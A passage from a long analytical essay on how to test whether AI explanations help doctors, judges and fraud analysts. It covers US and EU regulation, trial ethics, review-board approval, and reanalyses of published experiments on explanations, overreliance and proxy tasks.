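| Non-urgent list of options from the written record | Not a device if it meets all four criteria | Possibly a device |
| Non-urgent tool with a single suitable recommendation | FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules if it meets the other criteria | May lose this leniency |

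Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that FDA moved its restriction on urgent decisions from the third criterion to the fourth but did not explain when a decision counts as "time critical". FDA's examples offer some guidance, since a prediction of future heart problems can escape enforcement but one for the next 24 hours can't.

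An AI tool that counts as a medical device can still be tested in a trial. Under FDA's rules on investigational devices, a study that poses a significant risk needs approval from both FDA and the ethics board, while a lower-risk study mainly needs the board's. Since January 2024, FDA has allowed boards to waive consent in minimal-risk studies. A lab that tests a tool already on the market should check whether hiding part of the tool's output is consistent with its label.

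These trials could test assumptions behind FDA's fourth criterion. In experiments, explanations have sometimes made people rely too heavily on software, whereas FDA assumes that information about the basis of a recommendation protects against this. A trial might also show that doctors have time to use a three-line explanation in an emergency, which FDA assumes they do not.

### The European rules

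Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software that analyses a patient's data to help diagnose or treat that patient is generally a device, whether or not the doctor can review its reasoning. Hiding the explanation from one arm of a trial therefore wouldn't change the software's legal status. A study of a device's safety or performance in people is a clinical investigation, which needs ethics review and normally the participants' informed consent. The consent rules make an exception for some emergencies but, unlike the American rules, have no general waiver for low-risk studies. A European lab may therefore find a large sepsis trial harder to run than an American lab would, even though the software's legal status is clearer in Europe.

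The EU's AI Act classes AI as high-risk if it helps judges interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case. It also bans systems that rely solely on profiling or personality traits to predict whether someone will commit a crime, so a lab testing a bail score would first have to establish that the score falls outside the ban.

The EU AI Act largely exempts research done before a product reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. A developer that tests a high-risk system on real cases outside a supervised scheme (a "regulatory sandbox") must submit a plan to the national authority. If the authority doesn't reply within 30 days, the developer can usually go ahead. Participants must give informed consent, with an exception for law enforcement but not for courts. It must also be possible to reverse or disregard the system's output.

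The test may last six months, with one extension of up to six more. Many bail courts hear too few cases to complete a trial in a year. At Dane County's pace, the trial of criminal histories proposed earlier could take more than three years, so a European lab would need several courts, or one much busier than Dane County's.

*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that amendments to the EU AI Act, in force since July 2026, postpone the main duties for high-risk systems. These duties now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as courts and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The rules on real-world testing are in a different chapter of the Act, which had a general start date of 2 August 2026, so the delay may not apply to a lab's trial.

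### Whether withholding the reasons is fair

A study can satisfy all these rules and still seem wrong to judges, doctors or the public. If the AI's explanations might help a judge spot a mistake, it seems unfair to choose at random who gets that protection.

Fernandez Lynch, Greiner and Cohen respond to such objections in *Overcoming Obstacles to Experiments in Legal Practice* (2020). They say that legal professionals rarely test their own practices and are especially averse to randomised trials, even on questions as basic as bail. In an interview with Harvard Law School, Greiner, who also led the Dane County trial, said that critics often talk as if they already knew the answer. He argued that people can be deprived of something only if it would have helped them, and that choosing between options at random does no harm when nobody knows which is better, as with risk scores at bail hearings.

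Medical researchers call this uncertainty equipoise. As *Outcome-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* explains, an early version required the individual researcher to have no preference between the treatments. In 1987, Benjamin Freedman applied the requirement to the professional community instead, so that a doctor who prefers one treatment can still take part if experts disagree about which is better. The split doesn't have to be even. *Rejoinder* argues that if 40% of experts favour a treatment and may ethically give it to their own patients, it can't be wrong to give it to some patients at random.

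By this standard, a hospital can justify comparing predictions shown with and without reasons, because experts disagree about whether reasons help, but it can't justify a placebo arm in live care, because no serious expert thinks meaningless reasons are better for patients than real ones or none. A court can't justify a placebo arm either, since it would mean showing a judge false or irrelevant reasons about a real defendant. Placebo explanations therefore belong in studies where the decisions don't affect real patients or defendants.

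Equipoise also gives an ethical reason to care about sample size. *Outcome-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* describes the further condition that the trial must be able to help settle the disagreement. A trial of 300 patients that has little chance of detecting a plausible effect exposes them to risk and inconvenience while doing little to settle it.

Staff may remain unconvinced that a trial is ethical, particularly if they already use the tool. *A pilot randomised controlled trial of a critical time intervention* describes a British trial of support for people leaving prison. The organisation's leaders backed the trial, but many caseworkers believed that the support worked and thought it unethical to withhold it from vulnerable people. They continued with the trial after many discussions. As in court, explanations are easier to randomise before staff come to rely on them.

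The argument from uncertainty is weaker in court, because a defendant can object to being denied an explanation without claiming that it would have changed the ruling. Due process is partly a right to know and challenge the case against you, whether or not this improves accuracy. Evidence that explanations don't affect judges' decisions therefore wouldn't rebut the objection.

The objection is stronger if the trial hides the reasons from the defendant than if it hides them only from the judge, who must still hear both sides and justify the ruling. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed a judge to consider a commercial risk score at sentencing even though the developer kept its method secret. The defendant could check much of the information behind the score. The court also required written warnings and forbade judges to let the score decide the sentence. The case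 suggests that a missing explanation doesn't by itself violate due process, although it concerned sentencing in one state, not bail.

A lab could protect defendants by giving the reasons to their lawyers in every case. But a lawyer who sees that the score counted a dismissed charge will tell the judge, so a judge in the control arm would then have part of the explanation. The trial would measure the effect of showing the judge the reasons on screen when lawyers can already raise them. This effect is probably smaller, but it is the one relevant to a court that respects the defendant's rights.

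Greiner's other argument, which he made to Harvard Law School, is that when there aren't enough lawyers for everyone who needs one, a lottery may be fairer than letting someone choose who gets help. This doesn't apply to AI explanations, because software can show explanations in a thousand cases as easily as in one. A lab can justify withholding them only if there is real doubt about whether they help.

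Another ethical question is who bears the burden of experiments. In *Randomizing Law*, Abramowicz, Ayres and Listokin (2011) argue that governments should randomise many more laws and regulations. They note that past experiments have mostly concerned social services for poor people and penalties for offenders, and very rarely securities or tax law. A bail trial fits that pattern, but it can be defended on the grounds that the defendants in it belong to the group that would gain from better bail decisions. A trial conducted in a poor county to benefit a software company would be harder to defend.

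Officials may object to a trial because it challenges the idea that they are the best people to make a decision. They have to let a randomiser make it for a time, as Greiner explained in Law360's *Getting Random With Harvard A2J Lab's Greiner*. Judges give up less in a trial of explanations than in most trials, because they still make every ruling.

### How long approval takes

Approval can take most of a year, even for a study with little risk. *Impact of Institutional Review Board Practice Variation on Observational Health Services Research* (Green, Lowery and colleagues, 2006) describes the review of one observational study at 43 US veterans' clinics. The process took between 52 and 798 days per site, with a median of 286. The team designed the study to qualify for expedited review, but only ten sites granted it. Another 31 required full review, one exempted the study and one rejected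 it as too risky. The paperwork took about 4,680 hours of staff time.

These figures are old and come from a period when each site usually ran its own review. Since January 2020, the Common Rule has required most federally supported studies at several US institutions to use a single board. That should prevent 43 boards from reaching different conclusions. But each institution must document its reliance on the outside board, and its officials can still refuse a study that the board has approved.

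After the board approves a bail trial with HHS funding, the institution must also send the study to HHS and wait for written permission. The prisoner rules set no deadline for the reply. Approvals could take one year of a three-year grant, so it makes sense for a lab to apply while engineers build the link to the health record and run the silent period.

### Research or quality improvement

The Common Rule defines research by its purpose, as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". An activity that meets this definition is research even if it is part of an ordinary service programme. A lab therefore can't treat a trial that meets the definition as just another of the software improvements that hospitals routinely make without asking a review board.

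A randomised comparison can be quality improvement or research, depending on its purpose. A hospital that shows reasons on a random half of its sepsis alerts for three months, solely to decide which screen to keep, may be doing quality improvement. The same comparison is research if a university lab designs it to find out whether explanations help doctors in general. Patients face the same risks either way, so the boundary can seem arbitrary. A plan to publish a general finding is a strong sign of research, but publication alone doesn't settle the matter, since a hospital may want to describe a local improvement to others.

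Courts have a similar boundary. The Common Rule does not treat a criminal justice agency's collection of information as research if the collection is legally authorized and solely for criminal justice purposes. A county could rely on this when it checks its own bail procedures. A lab that wants to publish findings about judges and AI probably could not, because it has another purpose.

The institution should ask its review board to decide before the work starts, because a board can't approve a study retrospectively. If the hospital makes the change for its own reasons, a lab can study the results afterwards. Such secondary research on existing records is often exempt if the researcher can't identify the patients and doesn't try to. The lab avoids most of the approval process but gives up control over the study arms, the outcome and the length of the comparison.

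## Professionals deciding past or written cases

A lab that can't run a trial on live decisions can still ask doctors, judges or analysts to decide realistic cases in which their decisions affect nobody. The cases may be old records with the names removed or written descriptions of invented people. The lab doesn't need a link to a hospital's record system, the ethics review is lighter, and a placebo arm is acceptable. Several professionals can also decide the same case, some with an explanation and some without, which rarely happens in live work.

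### Building the test

The cases should be a random sample of those the professionals normally decide, including routine ones. Each case needs a reference answer, which sometimes comes from later events, such as a biopsy result or a disputed card payment. Otherwise a panel of experts has to agree on one, and they should not see the AI's output beforehand because it could bias their answers towards the model's.

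The lab also has to decide how many of the model's mistakes to include, because the overall result depends on that choice. In the first section's invented figures, an explanation raised doctors' accuracy from 87.5% to 93.1% where the model was right and lowered it from 40% to 27.5% where the model was wrong.

| Cases the model gets wrong | Correct with prediction only | Correct with explanation added | Apparent effect (points) |
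|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82.8% | 86.6% | +3.8 |
| 20% | 78.0% | 80.0% | +2.0 |
| 31% | 72.8% | 72.8% | 0 |
| 50% | 63.8% | 60.3% | −3.4 |

An explanation can improve decisions when the model is right and worsen them when it is wrong, so its overall effect depends on how often the model errs. A lab that makes half the predictions wrong to study overreliance might conclude that an explanation does harm, even if it helps on balance in real use, where the model is wrong in 20% of cases. The lab can include extra errors if it reports results separately for correct and incorrect predictions, then weights them by the model's real error rate. But doctors who notice that the model is often wrong may stop trusting it, so the share of errors shouldn't be far from the real one.

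The errors should also be ones the model would really make. In *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, Wysocki, Davies and colleagues (2022) gave 23 health professionals ten invented cases of patients with both cancer and COVID-19. A tool recommended admission or discharge based only on how severe the COVID-19 was. It wrongly advised discharging two patients who needed admission because of their cancer or its treatment. These errors are realistic because they come from a known gap in what the tool considers.

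But every participant saw one of these patients with the tool's score alone and the other with an explanation added. If participants did better on one, the reason could be the patient or the explanation. Rotating the cases solves this, because half the participants then see each patient with an explanation and half without. The order should vary too.

Leaving out a comparison arm can also spoil a study. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues describe an experiment in which five anaesthetists used records of past operations to spot patients at risk of low blood oxygen. They did better with an explained prediction than with their own knowledge alone. But nobody saw the prediction without the explanation, so the explanation may have added nothing.

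Finally, participants should have their usual screen and options, and about as much time as they have at work. A doctor given ten quiet minutes for each patient may read explanations that they would not open on a busy ward.

Such a study can be small if it mainly measures overreliance. By the earlier calculation, detecting the drop from 40% to 27.5% takes about 220 decisions per arm on cases the model gets wrong. If each doctor decides ten such cases, 44 doctors across both arms are enough. The study would measure overreliance on those ten errors well, but they are a small sample of the mistakes a model can make.

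### Fraud analysts as a test case

The most instructive example comes from fraud analysts at an online retailer, who work much as a doctor with a sepsis score does. A model scores each purchase for risk, and an analyst looks at the score and the record and decides within a minute or so. Approving a fraudulent purchase and rejecting a legitimate one both cost the retailer money. It usually learns of a fraud it let through when the card's owner disputes the charge, and it can put a dollar figure on each error, which is much harder to do for a night in jail.

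The selective labels problem still arises because nobody disputes a purchase that the retailer refused, so disputes can't show whether that purchase was fraudulent. A lab using such records should ask how the retailer decided which refused purchases were fraudulent.

The model gives each purchase a score from 0 to 1,000. The retailer automatically approves most purchases that score below 500 and refuses most that score above 617. Analysts review those in between, plus a few that other rules flag. They therefore work mainly on cases where the model's prediction is uncertain. An explanation might work differently for a confident prediction.

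Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, ran the original experiment with three of these analysts. The analysts first decided 200 past purchases from the transaction data alone, then 200 with the model's score as well, and then 300 with explanations from each of three common post-hoc methods (LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter). Each explanation listed the six features that moved the score most, in red if they pointed to fraud and green if they didn't.

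Analysts were 62.0% accurate with the data alone and 51.0% accurate with the score. With explanations, their accuracy was between 56.5% and 59.7%, depending on the explanation method. The score seemed to make analysts less accurate, and explanations seemed to recover at least half of the loss.

The evidence for this recovery is weak. Amarasinghe and colleagues write that the original team attributed a statistically significant gain in accuracy to explanations, but Jesus and colleagues report no significant difference between any of the three methods and the score alone. Even the fall from 62.0% to 51.0% is significant only at the study's 10% threshold, not at the usual 5%.

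The experiment also differed from the analysts' normal work. Half of the purchases were fraudulent, a far larger share than the analysts would usually see. They could only accept or refuse a purchase, although in live work they can also pass a suspicious one to a senior colleague. All mistakes counted equally toward accuracy, whether the purchase was for $10 or $1,000.

### Pricing each mistake

Amarasinghe and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the original, repeated the experiment with the same three analysts and purchases they hadn't seen before. This time 15% of the purchases were fraudulent, which is the true rate among those that analysts review. The team restored the option to escalate, used 500 purchases in each arm, and added two placebo arms. The explanations in one placebo arm listed features picked at random, and those in the other listed irrelevant features, such as the seconds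 in the time of purchase.

Instead of relying on accuracy, the team measured what the analysts' mistakes cost the retailer. Suppose a customer tries to buy something for $100.

- If the purchase is legitimate and the analyst approves it, the retailer gets the $100 sale and expects another $300 from the same customer over the following years.
- If the analyst wrongly refuses it, there is a 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing the future purchases. The expected loss is $50 + $30 = $80.
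- If the purchase is fraudulent and the analyst approves it, the loss is $300. This covers the item, the card company's charges and the risk of attracting more fraud.
- If the analyst refuses a fraud, the retailer neither gains nor loses.

The measure, called percent dollar regret, divides the total loss by what the retailer would have earned from perfect decisions:

regret = (0.8 × value of legitimate purchases refused + 3 × value of frauds approved) ÷ (4 × value of all legitimate purchases)

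The published formula adds the fraud penalty as −3, which would count a missed fraud as a gain. Anyone reusing it should enter 3.

An analyst can become more accurate and still cost the retailer more, because a missed fraud costs almost four times as much as a wrongly refused purchase. Take 100 purchases of $100 each, of which 15 are fraudulent. Perfect decisions would earn 85 × $400 = $34,000. An analyst who wrongly refuses 10 purchases and misses 8 frauds is 82% accurate and loses $800 + $2,400 = $3,200, a regret of 9.4% of the perfect earnings. An analyst who wrongly refuses 6 purchases and misses 10 frauds is 84% accurate but loses $3,480, a regret of 10.2%.

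A longer preprint of the study, *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), explains where the values come from. Customers returned to the retailer 2.3 times a year on average, and the team used this to set the long-term value at three times the purchase. The $300 loss and the 10% chance of losing a customer come from the analysts' advice. The 50% is a guess, because the data didn't show how many customers try again with another card. The team settled on all these values after the experiment, which would be a concern if the findings depended on them, but it reports that the findings hold when the values change.

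### No gain from explanations

| What the analyst saw | Regret | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Purchases refused | Purchases escalated | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 22.4% | 5.9% | 79.2 |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 17.0% | 2.2% | 51.3 |
| With SHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 13.7% | 3.2% | 67.3 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 40.5% | 15.5% | 2.8% | 65.6 |
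| With LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 38.7% | 12.2% | 2.6% | 57.7 |
| With random features | 9.0% | 82.7% | 38.7% | 13.3% | 1.2% | 56.3 |
| With irrelevant features | 9.7% | 81.2% | 29.9% | 12.6% | 1.6% | 62.2 |

Regret was 8.9% with the score alone and between 9.7% and 11.6% with real explanations, but these differences were not statistically significant. LIME had both the highest accuracy and the highest regret, so researchers who measured only accuracy might have recommended it. The placebo explanations did about as well as the real ones.

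Explanations also slowed the analysts down, and the slowdown was significant for SHAP and TreeInterpreter. The times in the table appear to include a ten-minute penalty that the team added for each escalated purchase. Without it, analysts took about 38 seconds with the score alone, 42 to 49 with real explanations and 49 to 53 with fake ones. The penalty accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds that the score seemed to save.

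The analysts nevertheless felt better informed with explanations. They said they were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone, and of between 27% and 36% with explanations. They also rated the fake explanations much lower than the real ones, but their decisions were no worse with the fake ones. A lab that asked only for the analysts' opinions would therefore have concluded that the explanations helped.

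### What three analysts can show

The three analysts were the retailer's whole team, so the study reflects how that retailer works, but three people can't represent fraud analysts in general. Amarasinghe and colleagues checked that the slowdown remained after allowing for differences between the analysts.

The order of the arms is a bigger problem, because every analyst began with the data alone, then got the score, then the real explanations and finally the fake ones. Practice, boredom or a growing willingness to approve purchases could therefore look like an effect of the explanations. The analysts refused 22% of purchases in the first arm, 17% in the second and 12% to 16% in the rest. In every arm with an explanation, real or fake, they also caught fewer frauds than with the score alone. The explanations may have distracted the analysts, or the analysts may have become more lenient as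 the experiment went on.

The study is too small to give a firm answer on accuracy. By the earlier formula, with 500 purchases per arm and accuracy near 82%, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 7 percentage points. For the share of frauds caught, the difference would have to be about 23 points to have the same chance of being detected, because each arm contained only about 75 frauds. The study makes a large benefit unlikely, but it can't rule out a small benefit or a harmful drop in the number of frauds caught.

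The two studies may disagree because of the artificial 50% fraud rate, which Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest may have upset the analysts' expectations and made them less accurate. One can test part of this explanation by recalculating the original results for a 15% fraud rate, assuming the analysts would have caught the same share of frauds and refused the same share of legitimate purchases.

| What the analyst saw | Original study, recalculated for 15% fraud | Repeat study |
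|---|---|---|
| Data only | 77% | 77% |
| Data and score | 72% | 82% |
| Data, score and explanation | 78% to 81% | 81% to 83% |

The studies' results agree for the data alone and nearly agree for explanations, but differ by ten points for the score alone. The apparent recovery in the original study therefore depended on an unusually poor result in one arm of 200 purchases. The artificial fraud rate doesn't explain that result well, since it was the same in every arm, but chance may be part of the reason. Whatever the cause, making the comparison arm much smaller than the others, as the original study did, is a poor way for a lab to save effort, because every estimate of an explanation's effect depends on that arm.

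### Radiologists and written reasons

A language model can explain its reasons in prose, which might be more useful to a doctor than a list of features. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested such explanations in 2026 with 101 US radiologists. Each diagnosed the same 20 real patients from a short description and at least one scan, typing an answer instead of picking from a list. The team randomly assigned them to work alone or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4, now an old model: a diagnosis, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

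Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone, and 7.2 points more accurate (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2) than those who saw the plain diagnosis. This is one of the most encouraging results for explanations from an experiment with professionals, but part of the gain may come from better diagnoses.

The model was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step and in 15 when it gave a plain diagnosis. If the model's correct answer on the extra case raised radiologists' accuracy on that case from 30% to 90%, that alone would raise their average by 3 points. Spitzer and colleagues tried to remove this advantage in two ways. In a statistical model that adjusted for whether the AI's diagnosis and explanation were correct, radiologists were still more accurate with step-by-step reasoning. When they kept only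 the cases in which all three outputs were equally right or equally wrong, accuracy was 94.0% with the reasoning and 89.6% with the plain diagnosis, but the difference was not significant. They note that this second analysis drops the cases where AI support mattered most.

The experiment also compares a long explanation with a short or missing one, rather than always with none. The "plain" output averaged 63 words and sometimes contained brief reasons, while the step-by-step version averaged 189.

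Spitzer and colleagues argue that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors notice the model's mistakes. Their figures support this when the reasoning is compared with the ranked list, but not when it is compared with the plain diagnosis. When the model was wrong, radiologists followed it 30% of the time with the reasoning and 25% to 31% with the plain diagnosis. With the ranked list, they followed its top suggestion 63% to 80% of the time. The model made only four or five mistakes in the two single-diagnosis conditions, so a few unusual patients could have produced these figures.

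A cleaner design would have all the doctors judge the same advice. The lab would first ask the model for one diagnosis per case, then show that diagnosis in every arm and add the model's reasons in only some. The drawback is that the model would have to justify a diagnosis it had already given, which might make its reasons less faithful to how it reached that diagnosis.

### Doctors choosing doses

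Such studies can be small even when the tool is already in live use. In the offline test of Zhongshan Hospital's insulin system, eight clinicians chose doses for 40 patients, first unaided, then with the AI's recommended dose, and finally with the dose and the reasons for it, with at least a week between rounds.

*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* reports that clinicians' average error, measured against doses set by three specialists, was 1.14 units unaided, 1.01 with the AI's recommended dose and 0.89 with the reasons added. A dose counted as acceptable if it changed in the same direction as the specialists' dose and differed from it by no more than 20%. The share of acceptable doses was 81.9% with the recommended dose alone and 84.8% with the reasons added. Neither improvement from adding the reasons was statistically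 significant, although the clinicians' confidence rose clearly, from 7.8 to 8.5 out of 10.

The eight clinicians made roughly 820 dosing decisions in each round. By the earlier formula, detecting a rise from 81.9% to 84.8% would take about 2,600 independent decisions per arm. Reusing the same patients makes the comparison more precise, but everyone saw the explanations last, after dosing those patients twice, so some of the improvement could come from practice.

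The team also replaced the real reasons with faulty ones in ten cases, without telling the clinicians. The AI's help became less useful and sometimes harmful, especially for junior doctors. The score combines accuracy with confidence, so it doesn't show how much worse the doses themselves became. Still, the result is a reason to test explanations for errors before junior staff rely on them.

An older study of intensive care, *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023), found that explanations had little influence on doses. In the study, 86 doctors prescribed fluids and a drug that raises blood pressure for patients with sepsis. Each doctor reviewed 16 patient cases, some with no advice, some with the doses other doctors had chosen, some with an AI's recommended doses, and some with the AI's doses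 and a list of the features that mattered most.

The AI's recommendation shifted the fluid dose by an average of 90 ml an hour compared with no advice, and by 85 ml an hour when it came with an explanation. Explanations didn't increase the shift in the other drug either. Doctors spent about the same time on each patient in every arm, so they may not have read the explanations closely. Some said the listed features made no physiological sense. Doctors' ratings of how useful the explanations were were unrelated to how closely they followed the explained advice.

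Experts don't agree on the right treatment for such patients, so the study measured the AI's influence on doctors rather than whether their decisions were correct. An explanation could help doctors accept good doses and reject bad ones without changing how far the AI shifts their decisions on average. Detecting that would require cases where experts agree that the AI's dose is wrong.

Nagendran and colleagues cite two experiments that did use wrong advice. In one, only 10% of 50 general practitioners correctly disagreed with an AI's wrong advice about a skin problem. In the other, explanations did not protect doctors from deliberately poor recommendations about psychiatric drugs.

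### Judges deciding written cases

All of these experiments tested fraud analysts or health professionals, and judges may respond differently. A bail decision is partly a judgement about what the law allows and how much risk the public should bear, so a judge may give less weight to a model's explanation than a radiologist does.

However, written cases would remove part of the selective labels problem for judges. Suppose a lab takes 200 past defendants whom a court released, of whom 50 went on to offend, and asks a judge to decide their cases again. If the judge detains 40 of them, including 18 who offended, there are 22 wrongful detentions and 32 wrongful releases, so the judge is right in 146 cases, or 73%. In a live trial, the lab could not identify the 22 wrongful detentions, because it would not see what those defendants would have done if released.

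The sample leaves out everyone the original court detained. These defendants probably looked riskier, and a good explanation may matter most in their cases. The lab can reduce the problem by using records from a court that released nearly everyone, but that court's defendants may differ from those elsewhere.

The lab should also use a model whose reasons, unlike the PSA's, the judge can't work out from the file. The lab should include summaries of both lawyers' arguments and limit each case to a few minutes, as in Dane County. At five minutes a case, a judge could decide 50 cases in just over four hours. Detecting a rise in accuracy from 70% to 73% would take about 7,100 decisions, or 142 judges. With an anonymous online study, the lab can recruit them from many courts without persuading any court to change its procedures.

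### Whether the answers match live decisions

Even a well-designed study of this kind assumes that professionals decide a past case much as they would a live one. The three fraud analysts said they had treated the purchases as they would a client's. But in interviews that Amarasinghe and colleagues describe in their preprint, the analysts also mentioned differences from live work. One found the experiment much less stressful because there were far fewer purchases to review in the time. In live work, managers often tell analysts what to prioritise, and may want faster reviews during a sale such as Black Friday. Analysts also get regular feedback on their mistakes, which the experiment didn't provide.

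At least some of the analysts checked the facts in the explanations against the record, which they might not have had time to do in live work. This could make explanations seem to slow analysts down more than they would in practice. The explanations didn't improve decisions, even though the checking gave them a better chance than usual to do so. However, the analysts received no feedback, which may have made explanations look less useful than they would be in practice, since analysts might have learned over several months which ones to trust.

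Written medical cases also leave out how a patient changes. In intensive care, a doctor gives some fluid, watches the blood pressure and adjusts the dose, but Nagendran and colleagues could offer only a fixed description. An explanation that seems unnecessary for a single decision might be more useful on the second day, if the patient hasn't responded as expected.

Live use also differs from the offline test in whether people look at the explanation. Clinicians at Zhongshan Hospital have to click to see the insulin tool's reasons, whereas the final round of the offline test included them. If few clinicians click in live work, the test probably overstates the average effect of the explanations.

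A lab could have the same professionals decide past and live cases on the same screen, then compare the results. If it can't randomise live cases, it can still make part of this comparison with the hospital's logs. When the ward normally shows a prediction with reasons, the lab can compare live decisions with those in the arm of its experiment that shows the same thing. It can measure how often doctors follow the model, how long they take and how often they open the explanation. A doctor who follows the model in 60% of past cases but 90% of live ones probably isn't checking its predictions as carefully on the ward.

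Old cases allow an even easier check, because the records already contain the original decisions. The lab can give professionals the information their colleagues had at the time and see whether they refuse, treat or detain about as often as those colleagues did. A large gap would suggest that the experiment has changed how people decide. A close match would suggest that professionals in this arm decide much as they would at work, but it doesn't prove that adding an explanation would have the same effect in live work. To find that out, the lab would also have to randomise explanations in some live decisions.

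## Simplified tasks, lay participants and automated measures

Even a study of past cases can need dozens of doctors or judges, more than many labs can recruit. A lab can cut costs further by giving participants an easier task, recruiting laypeople, asking for opinions instead of measuring decisions, or using no participants. All four shortcuts are common in research on explanations, and each can make the wrong explanation look best.

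### Predicting the AI instead of deciding

In forward simulation, people predict the model's output, so the lab already has the right answers and doesn't need biopsy results, an expert panel or two years of court records. The task works even for a bail score, where nobody knows the correct decision.

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) checked whether results from this task carry over to decisions. They showed online workers 24 photographs of meals and asked whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients. A simulated AI answered the same question and was right for 75% of the meals. Participants saw two kinds of explanation, each for half of the meals. One showed four photographs of meals that the AI treated as similar. The other was rule-based and listed the main ingredients the AI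 had recognised, so that people could apply general rules about which foods are fatty.

In one experiment, 183 people learned each meal's true fat content, saw an explanation and predicted the AI's answer. In the other, 102 people judged the fat content themselves. Of these, 65 saw the AI's answer with explanations, 19 saw the answer alone and 18 had no AI.

| | Predicting the AI, with examples | Predicting the AI, with ingredients | Deciding, with examples | Deciding, with ingredients |
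|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| People who preferred it | 62% | 38% | 37% | 63% |
| Correct answers when the AI erred | 40% | 41% | 63% | 48% |

People who predicted the AI's output trusted and preferred the version with examples, while people who made the decision trusted and preferred the version with ingredients. The preferences differed by 25 percentage points between the experiments, which is too much to attribute to chance.

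When the AI was right, people who made the decision did about equally well with either explanation (78% with examples, 81% with ingredients). When it was wrong, they were significantly more accurate with examples, even though most of them preferred the ingredients. The prediction task didn't reveal this difference, since overall accuracy was 64% with both explanations. A lab that followed the preferences from the prediction task would, by luck, have chosen the examples, which were better at exposing errors.

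Overall decision accuracy would also have hidden the difference, because the AI was wrong about only a quarter of the meals. It works out at roughly 74% with examples and 73% with ingredients.

The experiment is weaker evidence that explanations help at all. People who saw the AI's answer with an explanation were right 74% of the time, against 68% for those who saw only the answer. Buçinca and colleagues report this difference as significant, but their test treats every answer as independent, although each person gave 24. If each person's answers were even slightly correlated (an intra-class correlation of 0.02), the difference would not be significant. People without the AI were right 46% of the time on a yes-or-no question, no better than guessing, so they had little knowledge of their own to check the AI against, whereas a doctor usually has more.

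### Why the task might change the result

Buçinca and colleagues think attention accounts for these results. People avoid mental effort when they can, but a prediction task makes them study the AI's explanation. Participants in that task found the ingredient lists more demanding than the photographs, which may be why they liked the lists less. Someone deciding about a meal can skip the explanation and accept the AI's answer. The team suspects that people did this more often when they saw a list, and that the list also made the AI seem more competent. That would explain the higher trust and the missed errors.

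Some support comes from a follow-up in which 11 people made the same decisions while saying their thoughts aloud. Eight preferred the examples, as in the prediction task, perhaps because talking made them think about the explanations. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the group was small and mostly graduate students, and the researchers didn't measure attention directly. The preferences may also have a simpler cause, which is that a list of ingredients helps people work out how fatty a meal is but helps them less in guessing where an AI will go wrong. This wouldn't explain the missed errors, though.

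The prediction task was also flawed because participants knew the true fat content and could have scored 75% by ignoring the explanations and assuming that the AI was always right. They scored 64%. A lab that runs forward simulation should report the score this simple strategy would achieve, because a score that looks respectable may be lower than participants could get without explanations.

These experiments are six years old. They used a simulated AI and fixed explanations, and they predate the language models that now write reasons in prose. The team repeated both experiments with nearly the same set-up and got the same main results, but no outside group appears to have repeated them.

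Other researchers view prediction tasks more favourably. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) relies on what it calls an established positive correlation between how well explanations support prediction and how useful people judge them to be. But in the meal experiments, such judgements favoured explanations that led to worse decisions. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) makes the more modest claim that forward simulation is a minimal requirement. If people can't predict an AI's decisions from its explanations in a controlled test, the explanations are unlikely to improve decisions in practice.

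This is plausible, but I would not treat it as a law.

An explanation might alert a doctor to a low blood pressure reading she had missed, improving her decision without making the model easier to predict. Although poor prediction scores are a reason for doubt, good scores don't show which of two explanations a doctor should see.

Asking participants to predict a model's behaviour is the right task when people need to make such predictions in practice. A hospital's safety officer may need to know which patients a model will misjudge. A defence lawyer may want to know whether a client's risk score would fall if the court removed a dismissed charge. *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) calls the lawyer's task counterfactual simulation, which means working out how a model's output would change if its input changed.

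### Laypeople instead of professionals

Online workers are cheap and available within hours. At the rates Buçinca and colleagues paid, their 313 recruits cost $965 in total. But an explanation may affect someone who knows the subject quite differently from someone who doesn't.

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested both groups. *Nature Medicine* published the study on 4 August 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. The figures here come from the preprint.

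In the lay part, 623 people without medical training each looked at 12 photographs of moles and decided whether each mole was harmless or a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. They judged every photograph both with and without the AI, which was right on ten and wrong on two. The team randomly assigned people to see the prediction with only a confidence level, or with a heat map, similar images or a written explanation. GPT-4V, an older language model that can read images, wrote the explanations. It had to justify whatever a separate model had predicted, including the mistakes.

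| What laypeople saw | Change in accuracy when the AI was right (points) | Change when the AI was wrong (points) | Overall change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Prediction and heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Prediction and similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
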